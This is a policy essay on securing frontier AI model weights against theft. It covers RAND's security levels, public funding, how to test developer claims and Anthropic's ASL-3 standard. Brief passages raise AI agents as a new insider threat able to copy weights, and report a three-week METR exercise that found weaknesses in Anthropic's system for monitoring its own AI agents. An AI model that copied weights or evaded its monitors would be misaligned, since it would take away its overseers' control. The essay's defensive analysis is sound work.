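RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Several people who worked on that report have since joined a wider group to write *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The group includes Nevo of RAND and Lahav of Irregular, along with staff of Palo Alto Networks, Redwood Research and the Hoover Institution. *AI Security Priorities* argues that a small number of private companies now face threats from states that no single company can handle alone, and it calls for public investment in security measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially".

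The economic argument is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. A developer whose weights are stolen loses sales and its lead over rivals, but other people suffer if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or weapons, and the developer has no commercial reason to spend money preventing that harm. As a hypothetical example, if SL5 cost $4 billion and lowered the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, it would make commercial sense only if a theft would cost the developer more than $20 billion.

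| | Developer only | Developer and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a thief gets the weights | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss avoided (20 percent of it) | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost of SL5 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Net result | Loss of $2 billion | Gain of $6 billion |

The developer would turn the investment down, although society would gain from it. A government could change this by paying the developer at least $2 billion, or by making SL5 a legal condition for having such a model. The example doesn't show that SL5 is worth buying in reality, because nobody has reliable figures for the loss from a theft or for how much SL5 would reduce the chance of one.

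Developers lack government powers as well as money. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified intelligence about attackers and to help vet staff with access to sensitive systems more thoroughly than an ordinary employer can. They also want a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, including a credible commitment to defend it. A company can buy guards and better chips, but it can't run a security clearance system or threaten a foreign government with sanctions. SL5 depends on some of these powers, since its control list includes counterintelligence support for key staff and protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence.

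Gekker and colleagues based their priorities on the judgement of more than 20 experts. After a round of interviews, 14 workshop participants scored the most promising ideas for importance, and seven more experts rated how hard each idea would be to carry out. The team calculated a cost-effectiveness score from importance, difficulty and how much others were already doing. The table shows where the ideas most relevant to high security levels ranked in the two published top tens.

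| Idea | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 1st | Not in the top ten |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2nd | 6th |
| Confidential computing | 4th | Not in the top ten |
| Public-private partnerships on AI security | 6th | Not in the top ten |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies | 7th | Not in the top ten |
| Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 8th | Not in the top ten |
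| Specifications for top-tier attack tests | Not in the top ten | 2nd |
| AI security standards | Not in the top ten | 7th |
| Government-supported staff vetting | Not in the top ten | 10th |

The experts ranked joint investment by government and industry among the most important ideas but not among the best uses of effort, and did the reverse for written standards. Information sharing was the only idea in the table to make both lists, and it needs no public money for data centres. This supports starting with shared intelligence, vetting and standards while governments decide whether to pay for SL5 facilities. With so few participants, though, a different panel might have ranked the ideas differently.

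Some of the people making the case could profit from it. Irregular sells security tests and audits to AI developers and governments, and Gekker and colleagues disclose that their recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships could expand its market. Three of the twelve authors work at Irregular, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers look specifically for bias from these interests, which makes the argument more trustworthy but doesn't remove the conflict. The same conflict applies to the 2024 scale, because Lahav, who runs Irregular, co-wrote both documents.

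If governments funded SL5, taxpayers would pay to protect some of the world's most valuable companies. A government could justify the spending as protection for the public, much as it guards nuclear material in private hands, but it could then reasonably ask developers for something in return, such as inspections or a share of the cost. Otherwise a developer would have a reason to delay its own spending until the state stepped in.

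State support could also concentrate control over AI. A government would probably build only a few SL5 sites and admit only a few developers, which would gain an advantage over smaller rivals and universities. If the law also required SL5 for the most capable models, whoever ran those sites would decide who could build such models. The government would also gain power over the developers it admitted. If its intelligence services have a history of acting against domestic targets, a developer that relies on it for protection would be giving access to one of its possible attackers.

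Depending on a government also creates practical problems. A new administration could withdraw the intelligence or funding after a developer had built its systems around them. Developers with many foreign staff might lose people who can't pass government vetting. Outsiders would find it harder to check a developer's claim to SL5 if the evidence were classified. But SL5 still requires a state's help, so a government that rejects the support has to accept weaker protection or stop developers from building models that need SL5.

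### Whether a law should name a level

A legislator has good reasons to leave RAND's levels out of a law. RAND is a private organisation that did not intend its lists as a compliance regime and set up no regular process for revising them. A law that named the 2024 report would lock in its lists, including errors such as a reference to a nonexistent FIPS 140-3 security level. If the law instead automatically adopted RAND's future versions, a private body could change companies' legal duties without a vote.

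The levels' goals are also vague, which would make them hard to enforce. A court would have to decide whether a system "can likely thwart" a crime syndicate, with no stated probability or period of time. If an attacker broke in, the developer could say that its defences had made success unlikely and that it was unlucky, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove otherwise. Enforcing the list of controls would be easier, but it would punish a developer that had reached the same goal by another route. And if nobody can yet achieve an upper level such as SL5, a law that requires it for a certain kind of model would in effect ban that kind of model.

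European legislators have another reason for caution, because RAND's lists borrow mainly from American government standards. The EU Code's drafters always meant it to be temporary, and their third draft described it as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a recognised European body writes at the Commission's request. The chairs also asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. RAND's report doesn't provide for comparable reviews or updates.

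If a law or code names a security level, developers can't choose for themselves which attackers to defend against, or redefine the threat to suit their defences when they fall short. Terms such as "adequate", "reasonable" and "appropriate" security can mean SL2 to one company and SL4 to another. A named level also gives regulators in different countries the same starting point. Outside assessors already use the levels in this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), for example, notes that OpenAI's framework didn't specify security controls at a level generally aligned with RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4.

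A legislature could keep much of this benefit without citing RAND by copying the description of the attacker into the law. A rule might require protection against ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, and against any single employee with access to the weights. The legislature could then amend the figures itself, and a regulator could maintain a separate list of acceptable measures. Developers would all have to plan for the same attackers, but the rule would still need to specify how likely the protection must be to work, and over what period, before anyone could tell whether a developer had complied.

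## How to test a developer's claim to meet a level

A statement such as "our security is in line with SL3" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. Six questions, asked in this order, fill the gaps:

1. Does the claim concern the level's goal or its control list?
2. Which models, copies, sites and partners does it cover?
3. Which attackers does it exclude?
4. What evidence supports it?
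5. Who examined that evidence, with what access and what independence?
6. When does the claim lapse?

Scope comes before evidence because even a thorough test of the wrong data centre cannot support the claim. Suppose that Norvane, an invented developer, writes on its website, "We protect our frontier models in line with RAND SL3, and independent experts have reviewed our security." An official deciding whether to rely on this claim asks the company the six questions.

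### What the claim promises

Norvane replies that it means the goal of SL3, so it expects an attack by a crime syndicate or an employee to fail. It has most of the controls on the SL3 list, with three gaps. It doesn't screen staff with access to the weights every six months, it has one independent layer of defence instead of two, and 35 people can copy the weights, where RAND allows 20. These gaps would disprove a claim to meet the control list but not a claim to meet the goal. Norvane still has to give the official an argument for each gap, such as that another measure does the same job. It also has to define the goal numerically, because RAND doesn't, and it chooses a chance of less than 10 percent that any such attack succeeds in a given year.

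"Frontier models" turns out to mean the one model that Norvane sells. Its more capable successor is still in training at another data centre, under looser rules. Norvane also has checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and a cloud company holds a copy so that its own customers can use the model. A thief needs only one of these. If the copy of the current model at Norvane's site has a 2 percent chance of theft in a year, and the cloud company's copy independently has a 20 percent chance, the chance of losing at least one is:

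1 − 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.216, or about 22 percent.

If Norvane halved the risk at its own site, the total risk would still be about 21 percent. The official therefore learns little from a claim that leaves out the partner. A claim about weights also doesn't cover the techniques behind the model, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified a separate set of 44 attack vectors.

In a footnote, Norvane excludes "system administrators acting in bad faith". RAND's OC3 includes insiders with access to sensitive systems, so this exclusion alone means that Norvane can't claim SL3. It can claim protection only against OC3's outside attackers and some of Norvane's own staff. The official should also ask about the AI agents Norvane uses in its own work. RAND's insider is a person, but Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that developers need to treat their AI models as a new type of insider threat.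 An agent with an engineer's access to the weights may be able to copy them too.

### Who checked it, and for how long it holds

Norvane's evidence consists of a general security audit, a two-week penetration test of its public website and the experts' review. The audit and the test didn't cover the servers that hold the weights, so the claim depends almost entirely on the review.

The "independent experts" work for a consulting firm that helped design Norvane's access system and gets a third of its revenue from Norvane. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, defines third-party evaluation as an assessment by an organisation distinct from the developer. The firm meets that definition, but it is judging its own work for a client it depends on financially. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) examines independence more closely, asking companies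 whether their outside evaluators have financial ties to them, have a role in their governance or depend on them commercially.

The experts only read documents and interviewed managers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, distinguishes assessments that check whether a developer's own conclusions are well supported from assessments that apply independent methods. Norvane's assessment was the first kind. The experts can vouch for the company's reasoning if its documents are accurate, but they did not check whether the servers match the documents.

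The review is also 14 months old, and Norvane has since opened a data centre. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* calls for independent audits at least once a year that cover any material changes. A claim to a RAND level could reasonably expire after a year, or earlier if the developer adds a site, a partner or a much more capable model, or has a break-in.

A developer could also fall below its level without changing anything, if attackers become more capable. In 2024 RAND's experts gave an amateur at most a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system has since found thousands of such flaws and written working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but if similar tools become widely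 available, amateurs could carry out attacks that RAND expected only from professionals.

After answering all six questions, Norvane could truthfully claim only something like this: "In August 2025, consultants we pay found that our plans for protecting one model at one site should stop outside criminals. Nobody has tested those defences. The finding does not cover our administrators, our newest model or our cloud partner."

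### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm examined the controls that the company described | Whether those controls would stop a given class of attacker |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a working process for managing security risks | Whether the measures it chose are strong enough |
| FedRAMP authorisation | A cloud service met a US government list of controls | The security of systems outside that service |
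| Penetration test | Which flaws testers found in agreed systems within an agreed time | Flaws elsewhere, and methods the agreement ruled out |
| Red-team exercise | Whether a team reached a goal, such as copying a file, and whether anyone noticed | What a stronger team would have achieved |
| Published control summary | What the company says it does | Whether it does it |
| Outside review under confidentiality | Whether the real systems match the claim | Details that the public must take on the reviewer's word |
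| No known theft | Nobody has reported one | Thefts that nobody noticed or disclosed |

Business customers ask software companies for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 more often than for any other security credentials. The company chooses which systems each examination covers, so a valid report or certificate may not cover the systems that hold the weights. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that the scope includes a developer's training environments, its data pipelines and the infrastructure that serves customers. A customer can ask for the same information, and should also ask which type of SOC 2 report the company has. A Type I report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period of months. Neither credential grades a company by the attackers it can withstand, so neither corresponds to any RAND level.

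A FedRAMP High authorisation meets some of the SL4 controls, but not the hardware cap on outgoing data or the four independent security layers. It covers only the service that government agencies use, but the developer's researchers may work with the same weights on a different network.

Published summaries are weak evidence of what a company does, but they make later checks easier if they are more specific than "industry-leading security". If Norvane writes that no more than 20 people can copy its weights, an auditor knows what to count, and an employee who knows the real number is 35 can tell the statement is false.

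Confidential review gets much closer to the real systems. A commentary by The State of AI points out that defence contractors and drug makers handle very sensitive material, yet neither industry expects its customers to take the manufacturer's word. An audit of limited scope under a non-disclosure agreement lets an outsider check a claim without publishing anything that would help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors see a developer's non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. It also proposes AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. A company could then report one grade for its defences and another for how closely somebody had checked them. The developer and the auditor need to agree in advance on what the auditor will publish, or the developer can release only the favourable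 reviews.

The absence of a known theft is worth only as much as the developer's ability to notice one and its willingness to disclose it. Suppose the chance of a theft in a given year is 20 percent, and the public would hear of 30 percent of thefts. After a year without news, the chance that a theft took place anyway is:

(0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 0.15, or 15 percent.

The year without a reported theft has lowered the estimate only from 20 to 15 percent. If the public heard about 90 percent of thefts, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. State operations are probably the hardest to notice. Insiders can also take a lot of material, even from a well-defended company. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, although most people in the field regard Google as a leader in security.

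### What failed break-ins prove

Tests by hired attackers give the most direct evidence of whether a developer meets a level's goal. In a penetration test, the testers usually look for flaws in agreed systems. In a red-team exercise, they try to achieve something a real attacker would want, often without warning the staff meant to stop them.

Suppose ten teams independently try to steal Norvane's weights and all ten fail. If each attempt has a true chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest value of *p* that remains believable at 95 percent confidence, one looks for the value at which ten failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

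(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The ten failures are therefore evidence against success rates above about 26 percent, but not against lower ones. If the true rate were 26 percent, at least one of twenty attempts would almost certainly succeed. The next table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of tests.

| Failed attempts, with no success | Highest success rate still believable |
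|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 10 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

If "can likely thwart" means only that more than half of all attacks fail, five failed test attacks are enough to support the claim. Norvane's target of a risk below 10 percent a year requires 29, even if the system faces only one attack a year. At OC3's upper limit of $1 million per operation, 29 realistic tests could cost $29 million. To show that a system could face twenty attacks with a total risk of 5 percent, a developer would need almost 1,200 failed test attacks. No developer will run that many, so at high levels of assurance most of the evidence has to come from examining the design.

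The calculation also assumes conditions that real tests rarely meet. Ten attempts by one firm with one set of tools provide less information than ten by unrelated teams. Developers rightly fix flaws after each test, so the earlier results apply to a system that has since changed. The developer also has to report every attempt. If Norvane had run twelve attempts and not reported two that succeeded, the correct limit would be about 44 percent instead of 26.

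Above all, when testers fail to break in, the result applies only to attackers like them. Two people who spend two weeks on a penetration test have roughly the resources of an OC2 attacker. If ten such teams fail, that is evidence that the system meets SL2, but little evidence that it would stop a syndicate with $1 million or an employee who already has a login. A successful break-in is more informative, because a system that a small team breaks into at the first attempt is unlikely to stop a larger one.

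### Why no company can play an OC5 attacker

A test on the scale of an OC5 operation could take several years and $1 billion, so the developer would get the result after the model was out of date. Even with that budget, a security firm can't buy a state's secret techniques or the access the state has built up over decades.

The law also limits what a test can include. Norvane can authorise an attack on its own systems, but it can't give anyone permission to tap a telephone company's cables, plant a flaw in another firm's chips or blackmail an engineer. These are among the methods that distinguish a state attacker from a skilled criminal group.

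Testers can avoid part of the problem by starting with access that a state might already have. Norvane could give them an administrator's password, or control of every layer of defence but one, and see whether the last layer holds. RAND's rule that testers should attack each layer separately takes this approach. Such a test can show what happens after an attacker has got that far, but not how likely an attacker is to get there, and it won't reveal techniques that the testers don't know. Thiergart suggested that the US intelligence community could test developers' defences, which would bring the testers much closer to OC5. An agency might still hold back its best methods, since using them in a test could expose them.

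A claim to SL5 therefore has to depend largely on argument, which RAND's cautious wording for that level allows.

### What an auditor could fix

Outsiders can't verify most claims about weight security at present, for five different reasons. A good auditor could deal with some of them.

| Why outsiders can't verify the claim | Could an auditor solve this? |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps details secret for good reason | Mostly. The auditor sees them in confidence and publishes a conclusion |
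| The requirement is vague | No. The auditor can state an interpretation, but the next auditor may choose another |
| No recognised assessor exists | No. Some other body has to decide who is competent |
| A breach may have gone undetected | Partly. The auditor can test the alarms but can't prove that no theft took place |
| The developer relies on cloud and chip suppliers | Partly. The auditor can inspect suppliers that agree to it, but can't fully examine a chip |

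Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to solve, and developers may be keeping more secret than they need to. An attacker would benefit from knowing which behaviour triggers an alarm, but would learn little from knowing that a company has an insider threat programme. The developer can publish the fact that it has a programme and show only the auditor what triggers the alarms.

Even when developers hire auditors, there is still the question of who is qualified to do the work. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire a competent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, but auditors have no agreed method for checking a RAND level. Two honest firms could examine the same system and disagree about whether it meets SL3 because one counts two layers of defence as independent and the other doesn't.

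An auditor can test whether Norvane would notice a theft by placing a harmless file the size of the weights on its servers and trying to move it out. If nobody notices, Norvane's statement that it knows of no theft is very weak evidence that none happened. If the alarm goes off, the statement is somewhat stronger evidence, though a more careful thief might still have avoided the alarm.

Dependence on suppliers is harder to deal with because the developer itself may not know the answer. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that a customer of a hosted service can't see what software the provider runs and has to trust its account. He is writing about people who send data to AI companies, but Norvane is in the same position when it stores weights with a cloud company. Remote attestation, in which a computer proves to someone elsewhere which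 software it is running, could help. Apple and Meta use it for some of their AI services. However, Rescorla notes that most commercial versions can't resist an attacker with access to the hardware, which the cloud company's technicians have.

### Outside scorecards and one informed guess

Because direct checks are rare, readers often turn to published ratings of AI companies. The best-known figure on weight security comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on promises made to the US government, most of them in 2023. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at about 17 percent.

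Wang and colleagues broke the weight security commitment into three yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence that each company stores and uses its weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff whose jobs require it. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. Across all 30 questions in the study, the two agreed 76 percent of the time.

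| Companies | Weight security score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | 67 percent |
| Amazon, Google | 33 percent |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 0 percent |

The average of 17 percent comes from 8 points out of a possible 48. A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, and they acknowledge that a company may have kept its promise without publishing proof. Some of the companies with zeros hardly develop models at all. Meta was releasing its main models openly at the time, so it had no secret copy of those weights to protect. The scores also don't show what each company got credit for. Anthropic earned its 67 percent partly for an insider programme, which the researchers didn't find at OpenAI or Microsoft. Those two got credit for limiting access.

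A disclosure score doesn't measure security. A developer with SL4 defences would score 0 percent if it published nothing about them, while another could score 100 percent by describing a secure environment, an access rule and an insider programme, even if it ran all three badly. Restricting access to relevant staff is already part of SL1, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a developer meets SL3. The study does show how little the public could check more than a year after most of the companies had made their promises. It acknowledges that full openness could weaken security, but argues that the other companies could probably disclose more without harm, because at least one had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions.

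The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute had collected this evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

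None of these grades covers the protection of weights. The institute says that it "cannot assess" what companies invest in this, because they rarely disclose it, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The index does compare the companies' safety frameworks, including their provisions for outside checks. Anthropic promises a yearly third-party review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. OpenAI's framework calls for third-party audits of its security controls. The institute found no audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

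In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were still much lower. She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. Her view deserves some weight because she co-leads the task force on SL5, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. But she didn't name the companies or explain how she reached the estimate, so nobody can check it, and it is now more than a year old. She also didn't say whether she meant the levels' goals or their control lists. In the same talk, she mentioned that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which the SL2 control list forbids.

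## What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have claimed, and what outsiders could establish

Anthropic says it protects its strongest models under its own ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers less than RAND's SL3 because it leaves out the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic has also told the public about its failures, and no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outsiders therefore have more to criticise at Anthropic, but that doesn't mean its security is worse.

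### The promised list and the start of ASL-3

One critic has complained that Anthropic never published the fuller list of security measures it promised in 2023. The company published non-binding descriptions of planned measures in October 2024 and a list of ten controls in February 2026, but it did not compare those controls to RAND's lists. Whether either document fulfills the promise depends on how detailed a reader expected the list to be.

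In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model released under the ASL-3 standard, and kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2. Shortly before, Anthropic had revised the ASL-3 standard to leave out insiders with access to systems that process the weights. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates that revision to 14 May 2025.

The timing looks bad because Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it. An innocent explanation is that a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time is likely to discover which parts are impractical or badly aimed, and Anthropic did give reasons for the change. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the earlier version of the requirement.

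### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has the fullest official account of what ASL-3 covers. The standard still aims to stop most attackers, with three exclusions:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by compromising an employee;
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from software flaws unknown to the software's maker;
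- sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A junior technician with permanent access to a machine that processes the weights counts as sophisticated, while a highly skilled hacker in the sales department who lacks that access does not.

The table compares ASL-3 with the goal of RAND's SL3.

| Attacker | SL3 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate with $1 million | Covered | Covered |
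| Employee without access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Researcher or engineer with such access | Covered | Excluded |
| Technician at a cloud partner who can touch the machines | Covered, if this counts as an insider's access | Disputed |
| Non-state group with a state's resources | Beyond SL3 | Excluded |
| State intelligence service | Beyond SL3 | Excluded |

Like the invented Norvane, Anthropic could therefore claim at most part of the SL3 goal on the strength of ASL-3.

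The figure of about ten groups may also go out of date. It depends on few attackers being able to build new attacks from unknown flaws, and Anthropic's own Mythos models have made that work much easier. If fifty groups could do it in two years' time, Anthropic would have to decide whether ASL-3 excludes all fifty or still only about ten. Excluding all fifty would weaken the standard without changing its text, while excluding only about ten would require much better defences.

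### The ten published controls

In section 7.8 of the February report, Anthropic sorts attacks on the weights into six groups: attacks on staff devices, suppliers, buildings and cloud systems, plus misuse of access rights and removal of data. It says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. It does not name a RAND level. It then lists ten notable controls, five of which closely resemble controls on RAND's lists.

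| Anthropic's control | Closest RAND measure | What the public account leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | Output limits at SL3, hardware cap at SL4 | The rate, and which connections it covers |
| A second employee approves requests for access | Several people approve each full copy, at SL3 | How many people can make copies |
| Staff devices run only approved software | The same rule for every machine with access, at SL4 | Whether servers follow the rule too |
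| Hardware login keys | The same, at SL2 | Whether any accounts are exempt |
| Technical blocks on storing weights outside set locations | A few central locations, at SL3 | How many locations there are |

The other five controls limit what an intruder can do with stolen access. Only approved devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Staff with special privileges in the cloud must log in again every hour. Anthropic separates its more sensitive systems from the rest, collects security logs centrally, and rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks.

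These measures can strengthen one another. Suppose that a thief steals one logged-in session and wants to copy a 2-terabyte file, which is 16 trillion bits, before the session ends:

16 trillion bits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 4.4 gigabits a second.

If the company caps outgoing data at 100 megabits a second, the thief gets about 45 gigabytes in the hour, or roughly 2 percent of the file. The thief would then need about 44 more sessions, or a way to shrink the file, and each new login is another chance for somebody to notice. But this defense works only if the hourly limit also stops transfers already running and the cap is that low. Anthropic has published neither detail, and doing so might help an attacker.

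Outsiders also can't tell from Anthropic's list whether the company has all the controls RAND lists for SL3. Anthropic's list doesn't mention several of them, such as screening staff every six months or having two independent layers of defence. But Anthropic presents its ten controls as notable ones, not a full inventory, so it may have measures it didn't list.

### The dispute over partner companies

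Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic argued that selling through these services probably breached the company's own security standard. He reasoned that many people at the cloud companies can physically reach or log in to machines that process the weights, and that some of those companies' executives could get around supervision and have a commercial motive to do so.

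His argument turns on whether these people count as sophisticated insiders.

| Reading of "sophisticated insider" | Partner staff with physical access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with access to *systems* that process weights | Excluded from ASL-3 | The exclusion covers many people outside Anthropic, including some at rival AI developers |
| Anyone with authorised access to the *weights* | Covered by ASL-3 | Anthropic must be highly protected against them |

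The critic thought that the policy's wording favoured the first reading, and put the chance that a neutral third party would agree with him at about 75 percent. Under that reading Anthropic might comply, but its promise would be narrower than most readers expect. He thought Anthropic was probably in breach under the second reading. He believed that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical rack of machines running Claude could read the weights unencrypted.

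An Anthropic employee replied that he had always taken the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights. He wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently, even after asking colleagues. He made five further points:

- People outside Anthropic who fit his definition are probably outnumbered by those inside, and he doubted that thousands of partner staff had authorised access.
- Partner staff who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights are within ASL-3's scope.
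- His impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against them, broadly in line with the letter and the spirit of the standard.
- Authorised access doesn't imply that a person can carry the weights away, since a company can protect itself well or badly against people who have it.
- A theft by someone outside the standard's scope would still be a security incident.

He also said that the decision wasn't his, that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, and that he wasn't personally confident about how hard it would be for such people to steal the weights.

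Another participant defended the cloud companies. He pointed out that Amazon's Nitro system gives no employee, however senior, access to customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Physical access to a server is therefore different from being able to read its data. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He added that Anthropic itself had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical tampering, which suggested to him that they don't yet have those protections.

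The critic accepted that Anthropic had made its intended reading clearer, and lowered his estimate of how many people worried him to hundreds, or perhaps tens. They still disagreed about whether Anthropic was meeting its standard, and neither side had the facts to prove its case. Settling this would require knowing how many partner staff can reach the machines, whether the weights are ever unencrypted in memory those staff could tap, and how Anthropic tested its partners' controls. NCC Group's review partly answers the second question for one of three cloud companies. It is weaker evidence about someone who opens the machine, because makers of AI chips did not promise that their chips would resist physical attacks.

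In the February 2026 report, Anthropic still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", the wording its employee could not explain. Replacing it with "authorised access to model weights" would at least make clear which half of the argument matters.

### What the August 2026 report adds

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the report's appendix on weight security, which has the same ten controls and main exclusions. Anthropic says in the appendix that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of unknown flaws. This is credible about Anthropic itself, since a company gains little by admitting a weakness it doesn't have, but Anthropic can't inspect its rivals, so its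 claim about them is an opinion.

Anthropic gives three reasons why protecting the weights will get harder. It keeps adding computing power from several providers, whose security varies. Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers gain capability sooner than defenders do. Theft also becomes more attractive as other ways of getting an unrestricted model close. For example, stricter checks on customers make misuse through the ordinary service harder, which gives a determined group more reason to steal the weights. If this is right, a developer that improves its controls on customers also needs better security for its weights.

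Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, and ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one of the ten, the rule about a second employee's approval. A caveat could be trivial, such as an exception for a test system, or a gap that makes the control easy to avoid. Readers can therefore see from the public list which kinds of defence Anthropic has, but not how much any one of them covers.

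In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the critic thezvi (2026) found it unacceptable that Anthropic still treats state attackers as out of scope. He argued that it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model with outside users. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which reduces the number of people who can misuse it through an account but does not protect against someone copying the model's weights.

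A change to one of Anthropic's thresholds strengthens this criticism. Anthropic recommends security of about SL4 to the industry for AI that meets its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons. That threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who might make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may significantly help potential weapon makers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the SL4 recommendation might already have applied.

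### Who has reviewed Anthropic's security

METR (2026) reviewed only the February Risk Report's section on automated research. A METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, according to ai.rud.is, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Neither exercise tested whether an attacker could steal the weights.

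Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, and thezvi thinks it should at least request one next time.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if two conditions hold. GovAI explains that the model must be "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic must judge that it has significantly redacted the report. Anthropic therefore decides when its own redactions are serious enough to need checking. An outsider could review the weight security appendix without revealing any secrets, by reading the six hidden caveats and publishing one sentence on whether they change the conclusion.

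Anthropic gave one reviewer, an instance of its Claude model Mythos 5, wide access to company documents, message channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or concealed anything. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes, judged the section it reviewed largely faithful and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Publishing these criticisms was useful, but a company's own product can't provide an independent check. The criticisms also concerned the model's alignment, not the protection of its weights.

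### The plans for stronger security

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it may one day be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. One of its two main plans for this is a set of "moonshot" research projects, currently on provable inference and a mock secure research environment. The other is a long list of ordinary improvements, because an attacker needs only to exploit the weakest point. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of the list by July 2027.

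In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of the moonshot work from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on the ordinary improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, but it still planned to finish the first phase and reach a firmer view.

This doubt matters most for SL5, since SL4 doesn't require full isolation. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. If both estimates are right, Anthropic could have such a model before it has an isolated network to hold it. The target date for the ordinary improvements is also some months after the start of 2027, and Anthropic does not list them among the goals it expects to have reached by then. The company says it "cannot assure a specific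 level of effectiveness against future attackers".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes work already completed in a campaign that began in early April, after the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It then cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

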